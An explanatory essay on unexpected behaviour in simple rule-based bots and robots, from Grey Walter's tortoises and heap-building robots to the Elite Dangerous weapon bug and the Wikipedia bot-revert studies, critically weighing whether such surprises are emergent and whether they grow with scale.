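# Unexpected behaviour in simple bots and autonomous agents, and whether it grows with scale

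## What does it mean for a simple program to surprise its maker?

Programs and machines that act on their own sometimes do things their builders did not foresee. This happens both with large learned systems whose inner workings nobody can fully describe and with short programs whose every rule was written by a person. On Wikipedia, for example, two maintenance programs called Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other's edits to one list of mathematicians 41 times over two and a half years, according to the analysis notebook *Exploring the pages with the most reverts per page*. People wondered how a machine that only follows instructions could surprise the person who wrote them even before there were electronic computers, but the question of whether such surprises become more common as systems grow is newer.

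An agent is a program or machine that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Thermostats and warehouse robots are both agents. A bot is a software agent that does a narrow task online, usually by following fixed rules. Wikipedia's bots are typical. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), a study of ten years of edits, describes them as scripts that handle the encyclopedia's repetitive and mundane work.

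A surprise is an outcome that differs markedly from what the maker or observer expected. This definition closely follows *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories about programs that evolve by copying, mutation and selection. In that paper, the expectation can come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model, and the surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Surprise therefore depends on the observer as well as the system, and the same run can surprise one researcher but not another.

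Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that isn't in the rules for any of its parts and arises from their interaction with each other or with their surroundings. The philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergence" in 1875 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Emergence*), and scientists and philosophers have used it in different ways. Surprising behaviour isn't always emergent, since a typing error in a single program can also cause an unpleasant surprise.

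### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine could originate nothing: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Many people since have concluded that programmers have no reason to be surprised by their programs, because a machine does only what someone ordered it to do.

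Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered several versions of the objection and thought the best was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it directly. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because he would hastily assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit matched the voltage at another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

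One might object that this shows only that Turing was careless. He expected a slightly different objection, that the surprise came from some creative mental act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a man, a book or a machine. That is fair, but it does not address the carelessness. His next argument is better. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise us are assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. This assumption is often useful but false, and philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to making it.

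Lovelace and Turing can both be right, because her claim concerns where the instructions come from and his concerns how much anyone knows about what follows from them. Lovelace kept the two separate. She remarked that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out before, and she pointed to the astronomers who had calculated the moon's motion by hand. They knew how to do the calculation, but that had not told them the answer, and only 101 of about 295 coefficients in their published results agreed exactly. She blamed slips in the calculation, differences in the data, or both.

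Turing also described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. People sometimes conflate this example with the one about voltages, but someone watching the Manchester machine doesn't know its rules, whereas in the voltage example Turing knew the rules and lacked only the patience to work them through. An author who runs a single bot is in Turing's position. Once a stranger's bot appears on the same page, the author is also in the onlooker's position, because they don't know that bot's rules.

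### A test with an observer in it

By the late 1990s, researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and robots, were calling many things emergent. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that when a bank's accounting program misbehaves, the programmer debugs it, but when a society of artificial creatures does something odd, the researcher calls it "emergent behaviour" and moves on. They wanted researchers to have to pass a test before using the label, and took as their model Turing's test for machine intelligence, which replaces an argument over definitions with a procedure.

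The procedure needs a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three conditions:

1. Design. The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. Observation. The observer knows the design fully, but describes what the running system does as a whole, over time, in a language L2.
3. Surprise. L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link from the rules in L1 to the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

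The robotics researcher Luc Steels had called a robot's wall-following emergent because its controller consists of two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, and neither includes keeping a fixed distance from a wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because anyone who knows both behaviours can readily work out what the robot will do. In their view, needing a new word for a behaviour is not enough to make it emergent. A simulated ant's behaviour does qualify. The ant turns left or right according to the colour of the square it lands on, and after a long time it builds an endless repeating "highway", which even someone who has just read the rules does not expect.

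The second condition, that the observer must know the whole design, is more demanding than it looks. The two Wikipedia bots would qualify only if somebody had read the rules of both and was still surprised, and it is doubtful that anyone would have been. The test therefore covers only surprise that remains when the observer knows all the rules.

Surprise at a program's behaviour may not last. Ronald and colleagues think flocking was clearly emergent in 1987, when simulated birds following three steering rules first flocked on a screen. By 1999 the technique was so common in computer graphics that they thought one could stop calling it emergent. An obvious objection is that the program was the same in both years and only the audience had changed. If surprise disappears once somebody explains the behaviour, it seems to measure the observer's ignorance, which makes it a shaky basis for any claim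 about machines.

Ronald and colleagues accept much of this, acknowledging that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is. They are less interested in the initial surprise, which any novice magician can produce, than in how hard the observer must work to get from the rules to the behaviour. Lehman and colleagues answer that hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. A reader who finds a story obvious already has the explanation, which the experimenter lacked at the time.

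Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives a way to check a particular case. Ronald and colleagues mention a variant that does, in which the designer writes down expectations before the run. A surprise is then a departure from those written expectations, even if someone later explains it. This test works only when the designer made such a record, so it can't be applied to anecdotes that lack one.

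Some machines continue to surprise their engineers even after long use. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer with two commissions. One is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. The engineer can predict what the cart will do from geometry and experience, so a surprise would mean that something had gone wrong. The other is a robot that clears litter at night. The engineer evolves its controller by breeding from the versions that score best, and tests show that the robot picks up 72% of the litter. The engineer can promise the client that figure but cannot fully explain the robot's odd paths in terms of its sensors and motors. If the client wants the robot to work in a different building, the engineer can only evolve its controller again.

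Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise". The engineer still lacks a full understanding of the system, but the effects of that gap stay within bounds the engineer knows. They reserve "surprising surprise" for being utterly taken aback. The distinction is useful because it separates not understanding how a thing works from not knowing what to expect of it. The known bounds come from testing, not theory, so they are only as reliable as the tests. Ronald and Sipper recommend a stringent review of testing before any such product goes on sale, and they mention handwriting recognisers that developed "surprising allergies" once they reached the market.

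### Weak emergence

Two years before the emergence test, Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed a definition of emergence that doesn't depend on an observer. It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule, which he calls the microdynamic, that fixes how the state of each part changes, usually in response to its neighbours. The system also has external conditions: the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the result of every chance event if the rule involves chance. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result.

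The word "only" is essential to the definition. If a counter starts at zero and adds two at every step, anyone can work out by multiplication that it will reach two million after a million steps, without running it. When a program has no such shortcut, the work needed to predict its behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps ahead.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some starting patterns are easy to predict, such as a square block of four cells, which never changes. The R pentomino, which has five cells, spreads irregularly and throws off debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

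Someone who has run the R pentomino a hundred times will expect it to settle at step 1,103 but will still have no way to derive that result without simulating it. Bedau defines weak emergence by this lack of a shortcut, which he insists is a fact about which derivations exist. On his account, even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to run the simulation, only faster. The objection that surprise fades with familiarity therefore doesn't apply to his definition.

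Others have objected that Bedau's definition still depends on the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an argument by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what cannot be derived is about the limits of knowledge, and then offers an interpretation meant to make it a claim about the world. Bedau lends the objection some support by acknowledging that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. He says the claim rests on empirical support, which in practice includes the fact that nobody has found a shortcut, though there are proofs for some programs. Another worry is that the definition is too broad, since a knife's power to slice bread may well be weakly emergent from its molecules. Bedau accepts this and says that weak emergence is the rule, not the exception.

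That breadth is why weak emergence cannot stand in for surprise. A knife cutting bread is weakly emergent, but it surprises nobody. Surprise can also occur without weak emergence, as when Turing's voltages surprised him although a careful calculation would have given the answer. The quarrel between the two bots seems to be the same kind of surprise, because anyone with both sets of rules side by side could derive the loop in a couple of lines. Reading the rules carefully can prevent this kind of surprise, whereas the only way to discover a weakly emergent one is to run the system.

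### Four things people call unpredictable

"Unpredictable" covers at least four different situations, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another.

- The designer did not foresee the outcome. The R pentomino surprises the person who first runs it, and then does exactly the same thing on every later run.
- Repeated runs differ. Ronald and Sipper mention an evolutionary algorithm for packing products on a pallet, whose running time fluctuates wildly because it involves chance, although each packing it finds is perfectly easy to understand.
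- Tiny changes grow. Turing noted that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.
- A small system does not foretell a large one. In an atomic pile below the critical size, Turing wrote, the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away, while in a big enough pile it will very likely go on increasing until it destroys the pile.

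Differences between repeated runs of the same system on the same task are usually called run-to-run variation, and the growth of tiny differences in the starting state is called sensitive dependence. Neither implies the other, and neither implies that the designer will be surprised. A program that rolls dice gives different results from run to run, just as its author expects. Bedau treats sensitive dependence as one of several sources of weak emergence, since the behaviour of many systems without it can still be worked out only by simulating them.

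These kinds of surprise also have different remedies. A single trial run is enough to remove the surprise from a deterministic program that always starts in the same state. If runs vary, the tester needs many trials to learn the spread of outcomes. When small differences in the starting state can lead to large differences in behaviour, measuring that state more precisely helps. Testers can't learn much from any of these methods about a system ten times the size unless they have reason to think that size makes no difference.

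### Three kinds of scale

"Size" needs the same care, because a system can grow in at least three ways.

One possible source of surprise is the number of agents. Ten bots on a website form 45 pairs that might get in each other's way, and a thousand form 499,500. The count doesn't include how often those pairs meet, so it is only a reason to suspect trouble.

Scale can also mean the size or capability of each agent. Agents range from bots that look up what to do in a short table to those that run on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which developers now also use to operate software tools. A designer can list everything in the table, but nobody can do that for the network. However, a more capable agent may also do what people want more reliably, so greater capability could either increase or reduce surprise.

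The last is the amount of use, with the program and the number of copies unchanged. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 runs, independently each time. A hundred test runs have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and a million runs after release are almost certain to reveal it. In that case, heavier use only exposes an existing fault. Heavier use can also change the behaviour itself. Ronald and Sipper describe a program for sharing work among web servers that may perform well in ordinary conditions and then degrade abruptly when the load reaches saturation.

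## What have machines with a few fixed rules done that nobody wrote into them?

In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, in Bristol. They were unreliable, and in 1951 his technician W. J. Warren built six sturdier ones, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. People called them tortoises because of their shells. They could not learn, and their whole control system consisted of two valves, two relays and a few switches.

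Walter wanted to test the idea that rich behaviour may depend less on the number of nerve cells in a brain than on how they connect. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, quotes his reasoning that a creature with only two cells, A and B, would have seven modes. Neither cell may be active, A alone, B alone, or both independently. A may also drive B, B may drive A, or each may drive the other, in which case the behaviour alternates. Walter added that an onlooker could identify the first four modes by watching, but would have to interfere with the connections to identify the other three.

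### Grey Walter's tortoises

One motor drove the tortoise's front wheel. A second motor turned that wheel round and round on its upright axis, always in the same direction. A photoelectric cell turned with the wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was heading. The shell hung from a rubber mount and closed a switch if something pushed it or a slope tipped it. The valves amplified the signal from the cell, and the relays switched the motors. Holland's reconstruction from Walter's notes, together with the motor speeds in Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, gives these rules:

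| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | Loops that drift across the floor |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | A run towards the light, with repeated corrections |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | A curve away from the light |
| Shell pushed or tipped | Relays switch back and forth about once a second | The same | Butting, turning and recoiling, whatever the light |

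The room shaped the rest of the behaviour, much as the ground shapes an ant's winding path in a well-known example by the economist Herbert Simon. Walter expected much of this. He listed "free-will in the sense of unpredictability" among the things the model should have, and demonstrated it by starting Elsie midway between two equal lights. As the cell scanned the room, it met one light before the other, which broke the tie.

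Walter did not expect the tortoise to flicker and jig, as he described it, at its reflection in a mirror. He had connected a small lamp to the steering motor to show when the motor was running. In front of the mirror, the tortoise's photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, which stopped the steering motor and put out the lamp. With no light to respond to, the motor started again and the lamp came back on. This is a feedback loop, in which an agent's output comes back to it as input, in this case through the mirror.

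In a 1954 talk reproduced on the history page *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, Walter called the behaviour "quite frankly, surprising to us" and admitted that he should have predicted it. He was right, since anyone with the circuit diagram could derive the loop in a few steps. Turing was surprised by his voltages in the same way.

Walter also wrote that if an animal behaved like this, a biologist would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition, because the dance occurred only when the machine was responding to itself. But by his own account, a white surface could set it off too. The circuit was responding to reflected light in both cases, and it seems a stretch to call that recognition.

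It is also unclear what Walter saw. The surviving photograph is a long exposure in which a candle on Elsie's back traces her path. Holland points out that the candle was by far the brightest light in the scene and, unlike the lamp, did not go out when the cell detected it. Another caption from the same collection describes Elsie chasing the reflection of her own candle in a fire-screen, so candles were bright enough to attract her. The photograph shows a regular zigzag, which Holland reads as ordinary light-seeking interrupted by bumps against the glass. It looks nothing like the irregular path in the drawing Walter published in 1950. In Boden's description of the "minuet", the tortoise touches the mirror, backs off and returns, which is closer to the photograph than to Walter's flickering lamp, so the same name seems to have been used for two different mechanisms.

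Replicas have not settled the matter. The University of the West of England built two in 1995, using many original parts, and according to its archive they accurately reproduce the original behaviour. But the history page says its writer was told on a visit in 2009 that the replicas could not satisfactorily reproduce the mirror behaviour. This is hearsay, but it concerns the behaviour in dispute. The loop follows from the circuit and Walter reported it at first hand, but the photograph does not confirm it.

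The evidence for one planned behaviour is even weaker. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its amplifier weakened, so it would start to approach a lamp that had repelled it when the battery was full. Walter put a lamp and a charger in a hutch, expecting the tortoise to go in when its battery was low and leave once it had recharged. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever succeeded. A BBC newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but he thinks someone had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement.

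### Braitenberg's vehicles

Walter had noticed that watching a machine may not reveal its connections. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg wrote a book about the same difficulty, *Vehicles* (1984), in which he describes imaginary machines and invites the reader to watch them as if they were animals.

One of the simplest of these machines has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each of its two wheels. More light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster. Suppose each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and a lamp stands ahead and to the left. The left sensor gets more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. As it gets further away, both wheels slow down. To an onlooker, the vehicle seems afraid of the lamp.

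Crossing the two wires, and changing nothing else, makes the left sensor drive the right wheel, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. As it gets closer, more light falls on both sensors and it goes faster, until it hits the lamp at speed, and this time the onlooker sees aggression.

When the lamp is directly ahead, both sensors get equal light, both wheels turn equally fast, and even the "frightened" vehicle drives straight at the lamp. With uncrossed wires, any small deviation grows, because turning slightly right exposes the left sensor to more light and turns the vehicle further right. With crossed wires, the deviation shrinks. The apparent difference in temperament comes from the heading being unstable with uncrossed wires and stable with crossed ones.

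People see fear or aggression in the vehicle because its movements match cues that are usually reliable in animals. An animal that speeds away from something nearby is usually afraid of it. The vehicle moves the same way, but nothing inside it represents danger or even a lamp. Braitenberg concluded that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out from its behaviour how it works inside.

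These are thought experiments, so they can't establish how often real machines surprise people. The designer of a vehicle wouldn't be surprised, but the experiments show how an onlooker can be badly wrong about a machine with two wires.

### Robots that make heaps

In notes from about 1960, which Holland prints in full, Walter described a robot tortoise moving among light, low obstacles. It pushed them aside and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall. He attributed this apparent tidiness to simple reflexes, but gave no count of how often it happened.

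Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, did count. They put 81 small pucks on a regular grid in a square arena 2.5 metres across and released between one and five robots, each with a C-shaped scoop in front. The robots had no map or memory of places and no means of signalling to each other. They followed three rules:

1. Drive straight ahead.
2. On detecting an obstacle, turn away through a random angle, keeping any pucks in the scoop. Pucks do not count as obstacles.
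3. When three or more pucks press on the scoop, reverse for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, then turn through a random angle.

The second rule takes priority over the third. No rule mentions a heap, and a robot cannot tell three pucks from thirty.

The researchers wanted the robots to gather the pucks into a heap, as ants do with their dead, and planned to keep adjusting the robots until it worked. Within about ten minutes the robots had made many small clusters, which then gave way to a few large ones. To the researchers' "initial surprise", these crude rules eventually put all 81 pucks in a single pile.

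They explain this by what happens when a robot hits a cluster. A robot with an empty scoop can only take pucks away, and only by grazing the edge, because a more direct hit presses three pucks against the scoop and makes the robot back off. A robot already pushing two pucks leaves them wherever it hits the cluster. A robot pushing one puck may add or remove pucks, but is more likely to add them.

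Large clusters tend to gain pucks at the expense of small ones. A roughly round cluster of *n* pucks has a radius proportional to the square root of *n*, so a cluster of 40 is twice as wide as a cluster of 10 and about twice as likely to receive the load of a robot pushing two pucks. The strip along the edge where a robot can take a puck narrows slightly as the cluster grows. Because the total number of pucks is fixed, one cluster eventually gets them all. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which one agent changes the surroundings and those changes steer what the next agent does. It also works with a single robot, which responds to its own earlier work.

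This result is a good candidate for the emergence test of Ronald and colleagues. The observers had written every rule, described the result in terms the rules don't contain, and said it surprised them. They explained it afterwards, and the explanation takes some work to follow.

The average time to finish fell with each added robot up to three, then rose with four and five. In a separate test, Beckers and colleagues counted just over 100 more encounters between robots in 20 minutes with four robots than with three. Each encounter occupies two robots for about four seconds, so the extra encounters took up more than 13 of the 20 robot-minutes that the fourth robot added.

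That still leaves the fourth robot with nearly seven useful minutes, so lost time alone cannot explain why four robots were slower than three. The researchers' other suggestion must be part of the explanation. Two robots that meet beside a cluster may destroy it as they turn away from each other, because avoiding obstacles takes priority over dropping pucks. The researchers ran each group size only three times, which is enough to suggest that there is a best number of robots but not to establish that it is three.

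The researchers also tried to choose where the pile would form by putting a large saucer in the arena. Three robots built their pile around it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than their average without it. Then the researchers set out a plate and a saucer as rival sites for the pile. When they ended that run after 300 minutes, the plate was sitting on a heap that held most of the pucks, and the robots were gradually shifting the saucer towards it. The researchers remarked that neither would have happened in a simulation. A simulation contains only the physics that somebody puts in, and it is hard to imagine anyone thinking to let the plate ride up onto the pucks.

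Maris and te Boekhorst (1996) got heaps from even simpler robots, which had two infrared sensors and a rule for avoiding obstacles. The sensors pointed off to either side, so a robot couldn't detect a cube directly in front of it and pushed the cube along. When it detected another object to the side, it turned away and left the cube near that object. Repeated many times, this behaviour produces heaps, although each robot's rule is only to turn away from whatever its sensors detect. The paper's title describes this as heap formation "through behavioral error".

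A robot that pushes blindly will also push cubes against the wall, where they are hard to recover. Maris and te Boekhorst treated those cubes as lost when counting heaps, which is reasonable, but an observer who included them might describe the same run as tidying the edges of the room, much as Walter did.

### Programs that talk to each other

Conversation is harder to judge, because people readily read meaning into what programs say. In 1972 researchers connected two talking programs, PARRY and DOCTOR, over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had written PARRY to imitate a paranoid patient. It kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust and used them to choose its replies. DOCTOR, a script for Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, looked for keywords and turned the other party's statements into a therapist's questions.

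In the transcript that the network engineer Vint Cerf circulated in 1973, DOCTOR kept asking questions, while PARRY talked about horse racing and became irritable. Neither behaviour was much of a surprise, since Colby had written the irritability and Weizenbaum the questions. But neither man had written the particular exchange, in which each program's output triggered the other's next rule.

In August 2011 Igor Labutov and Jason Yosinski, doctoral students at Cornell University, had two chatbots called Alan and Sruthi talk for a minute and a half. The bots were soon arguing about what they had just said, whether they were robots, and God. *Even Good Bots Fight* calls this the first ever conversation between two simple artificial agents, but the exchange described above took place 39 years earlier.

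The same paper treats the quarrel as a demonstration that bots designed to collaborate can fall into conflict by accident, but 90 seconds of chat is weak evidence for that. Both voices ran on Cleverbot, an online program that draws its replies from things people have typed to it, so it doesn't strictly belong among machines with fixed rules. People often accuse such programs of being robots, and the accusations in the clip probably came from what those people typed. One clip also can't show how often two copies of Cleverbot would quarrel.

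### Superweapons in a computer game

Game developers often say that their characters surprise them. Stolk (2013), in *Emergent Behaviour*, calls the software that controls these characters the main source of emergent behaviour in games. He favours a planner, which is given a set of goals and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects. It can then combine actions into solutions the developer did not know about. This is plausible, but the surprise he reports from his own game is not evidence about game characters, because it came from a human player. An opponent in an online buggy battle pushed Stolk's overturned vehicle back onto its wheels before shooting it.

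A much more famous case came from *Elite Dangerous*, a multiplayer space game by the British studio Frontier Developments. A 2016 update made the computer-controlled pilots better in combat, let them pull players out of high-speed travel, and gave them upgraded weapons. Players soon complained of enemies they could not beat. Digital Spy ran the popular version of the story under the headline *Elite's AI created super weapons to hunt down players* (2016), and PC Gamer wrote in *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* that the AI was building entirely new weapons.

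The developer, Frontier Developments, gave a more mundane explanation in its *NPC AI update*, saying that the odd attacks seemed to come from "some form of networking issue" that let the characters' weapon statistics merge. One result was a rail gun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. Mark Allen, a Frontier programmer, called the problem a "bug" in a post that players copied to another forum under the heading *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016).

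Nothing in Frontier's explanation involves a pilot comparing designs or choosing a better gun, although its statement that the fault "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities" makes the pilots sound like inventors (NPC stands for non-player character). The "hunting" doesn't require such cleverness either. According to MCV's *Frontier pulls new feature after Elite's AI hunts players*, the update had deliberately improved the pilots' fighting and their ability to intercept players, and the faulty weapons made those changes far more dangerous. The patch that removed the weapons also changed when pilots decide to attack.

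One way to tell such a fault from emergence is to check the parts one at a time. In *Elite Dangerous* a part broke its own rule, because a rail gun did not fire at a rail gun's rate. Repairing that part removes the superweapons and leaves the pilots flying and shooting as designed. When Walter's robot faced the mirror, every part worked. The lamp lit when the steering motor ran, the cell responded to light, and the relay switched the motor.

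The heaps of Maris and te Boekhorst are harder to classify. One would want an avoidance rule to make the robots avoid cubes in front of them, and this one didn't, even though the sensors and motors worked as built. The heaping is emergent relative to the written rules but an error relative to their purpose. Calling a behaviour a bug therefore doesn't settle whether it is emergent, unless the bug is a part failing to follow its own rule.

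This check requires access to the parts, which players and reporters did not have. At the end of May 2016, Frontier removed the upgrades so that it could examine the pilots' behaviour separately, according to a Eurogamer report preserved in the AI Incident Database. By the start of June it had its networking explanation. That explanation is tentative and gives no details of how the statistics became mixed, so it is much less complete than a tortoise's circuit diagram. It is still better evidence than the headlines, because their writers had seen only the weapons.

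## Do well-meant bots fight each other?

Claims that bots fight each other are easier to check on Wikipedia than in a computer game, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages and bot owners discuss their plans there in public. In February 2017 newspapers reported that Wikipedia's maintenance bots had been fighting each other for years, based on *Even Good Bots Fight*, by Milena Tsvetkova and three colleagues at the University of Oxford. Nine months later two other researchers published a check of the claim. They had counted the same kind of event as Tsvetkova's team but concluded that nearly all the supposed fighting was routine work.

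### Reverts, approval and language links

A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing any changes made since. Researchers can find reverts automatically by computing a short code, called a hash, from the full text of each version and looking for versions whose code matches an earlier one. Studies of human editors had found that many reverts on a page are a strong sign of conflict, and the Oxford team applied the same measure to bots.

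Bots need permission to edit articles. On English Wikipedia, the owner describes a specific task to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that has existed in some form since 2004. Any editor can raise a concern, owners have to respond, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. The Oxford team thought the bots probably clashed because owners had no formal mechanism for coordinating, which slightly overstates the lack of coordination. Reviewers can ask about conflicts between bots, though only those that somebody has thought of. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013), for example, a reviewer asks how a proposed bot would avoid colliding with two others already doing the same job.

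Many of the bots maintained links between language editions. Before 2013, each edition's article on a topic such as Japan carried its own hidden list of links to the others. If fifty editions had the article and one renamed it, the other forty-nine lists needed correcting, and bots did most of this work. In early 2013 many editions began taking the links from Wikidata, a shared database, which made the hidden lists redundant.

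### What the Oxford team counted

The team studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from the site's launch in January 2001 to a date between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the edition. They began with 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, checked who owned each one, and kept 1,549.

For every pair of bots they drew a line that starts at zero, rises by one each time the first bot reverts the second, and falls by one each time the second reverts the first. They called this line a trajectory and described it with three numbers, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reverts each bot made against the other:

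- Latency is the average of log₁₀ of the time in seconds between one revert and the next.
- Imbalance is |*r*₁ − *r*₂| / (*r*₁ + *r*₂), the share of reverts that the other bot never returned.
- Reciprocity is the number of times the line changes direction, divided by *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1, the most it could change.

If two bots take turns making six reverts, imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 1. If one bot makes all six, imbalance is 1 and reciprocity is 0. If one makes the first three and the other makes the last three, imbalance is 0 but reciprocity is 1/5.

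The typical gap between reverts was about a month for bots, while gaps for humans clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. The team used an algorithm to sort the pairs with more than five reverts into four types. In English, 52% of bot pairs fell into the two more balanced types, compared with 42% of human pairs, although the most balanced type was more common among humans (23% versus 12%). The team did not claim that these types were natural, and in one of their two statistical checks the data did not appear to cluster well.

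Exchanges between bots were more balanced in smaller editions. The most balanced type made up 12% of bot pairs in English but 31% in Hungarian and 29% in Hebrew. The team took this as a hint that conflict is more likely where there are fewer bots, which is odd because coordination should be easier there. The hint is weak, since balance describes the shape of an exchange, not how often exchanges happen. The team also suggested a simpler explanation, that bots do more of the editing in small editions and so run into each other more.

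### Per bot or per edit

Over the decade, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times. *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, misreported this as "three times the rate of human reverts". The ratio is 35, but comparing reverts per editor is wrong because bots make far more edits than people do.

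Dividing by the number of edits reverses the result. On English Wikipedia there were 0.002 bot-bot reverts per bot edit and 0.079 human-human reverts per human edit, so by this measure people reverted each other about forty times as often as bots did. *Even Good Bots Fight* includes both sets of figures and a warning that the higher count per bot does not mean bots fight more than humans.

The comparison between language editions has the same flaw. Bots on German Wikipedia reverted each other 24 times on average, and bots on Portuguese Wikipedia 185 times. Allowing for how much the bots edit shrinks this nearly eightfold gap to about one and a half times, based on the Oxford team's table, which lists 0.006 reverts per edit for Portuguese and 0.004 for German. The team wrote that the difference disappears.

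Even so, six months later one of the team, Taha Yasseri, repeated the contrast in *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017), the essay where he claims that unpredictability grows exponentially with the number of individuals. He wrote that German bots collaborate much more efficiently than Portuguese ones and that only differences between their human owners can explain it. His own paper had already offered a more ordinary explanation, that the Portuguese bots were busier.

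### What the reverts were for

Doubts about the study were public by then. Aaron Halfaker, a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had criticised it in June 2017 in a research round-up, *Wikipedia bots fight* (the title continues "or do they?"; Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017). That November, he and Stuart Geiger, an ethnographer at Berkeley, published a longer check, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017). Both men had been Wikipedia volunteers for over ten years.

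Yasseri told the Guardian, in a report reposted by Columbia Engineering, that his team had expected to find very little conflict because the bots seemed so boring. Geiger and Halfaker had different expectations because they knew what the bots were for. They were surprised that anyone had found so much conflict, since almost a decade of research on how Wikipedia governs its bots had not mentioned it on that scale.

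They collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven editions up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. The median article revert undid an edit that was 62 days old, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on the same article. Neither figure looks much like fighting, so they picked cases from the middle and the extremes of the data and read the related page histories, approval requests and discussions.

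One pair they examined was Xqbot and DarknessBot, which the Oxford team had mentioned in interviews. Both bots tidy redirects, the pages that forward a reader from one title to another. A redirect that leads to a second redirect is called a double redirect, and the remedy is to point the first page straight at the article. Both bots used the same published code to do this. Geiger and Halfaker followed what happened to a page called "Japan-United States relations", spelled with a hyphen:

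1. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article to use a longer dash, and the hyphenated page became a redirect to the new title.
2. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash. The hyphenated page now led to a redirect, and within five hours Xqbot pointed it at the spaced title.
3. That September a third editor removed the spaces again. DarknessBot found the new double redirect and pointed the hyphenated page back at the unspaced title.

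DarknessBot's edit restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counts as a revert. Within minutes, DarknessBot made 24 more such reverts on other redirects to the same article. But both bots were following the same rule, and would have made the same edits if they had swapped places. Only the editors who renamed the article could be said to disagree, and they may just have been following a style guide that had changed in the meantime.

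According to the Guardian report, Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's, across 3,629 articles, or roughly one revert per article. The Oxford trajectories combine all the reverts between two bots across pages, so thousands of separate corrections can look like one long, evenly matched fight. This also helps explain how 46% of the bot pairs in the Oxford data for English could have reverted each other when so few bots returned a revert on the same page.

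Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia, which on a simple count would make it the most aggressive bot in the site's history. Its owner, Adam Shoreland, had asked in February for permission to remove language links that Wikidata now supplied. The bot checked whether an article was in Wikidata and removed only the links listed there. The approvals group approved the request within two days, and Shoreland also sought approval from other Wikipedia editions.

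The count of Addbot's removals needs some caution, because Geiger and Halfaker's yearly totals show only 99,694 bot-bot reverts in English articles for all of 2013. If both figures are right, at least 46,920 of the removals must have been on other kinds of page, such as categories. The paper does not reconcile the two.

People could still reasonably question whether the job was worth doing. Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a discussion of the move, includes advice against edits that only remove language links, on the grounds that they would add over four million edits to the database for no good reason. This disagreement between people about what bots should do would not show up as a revert unless somebody built a bot to put the links back.

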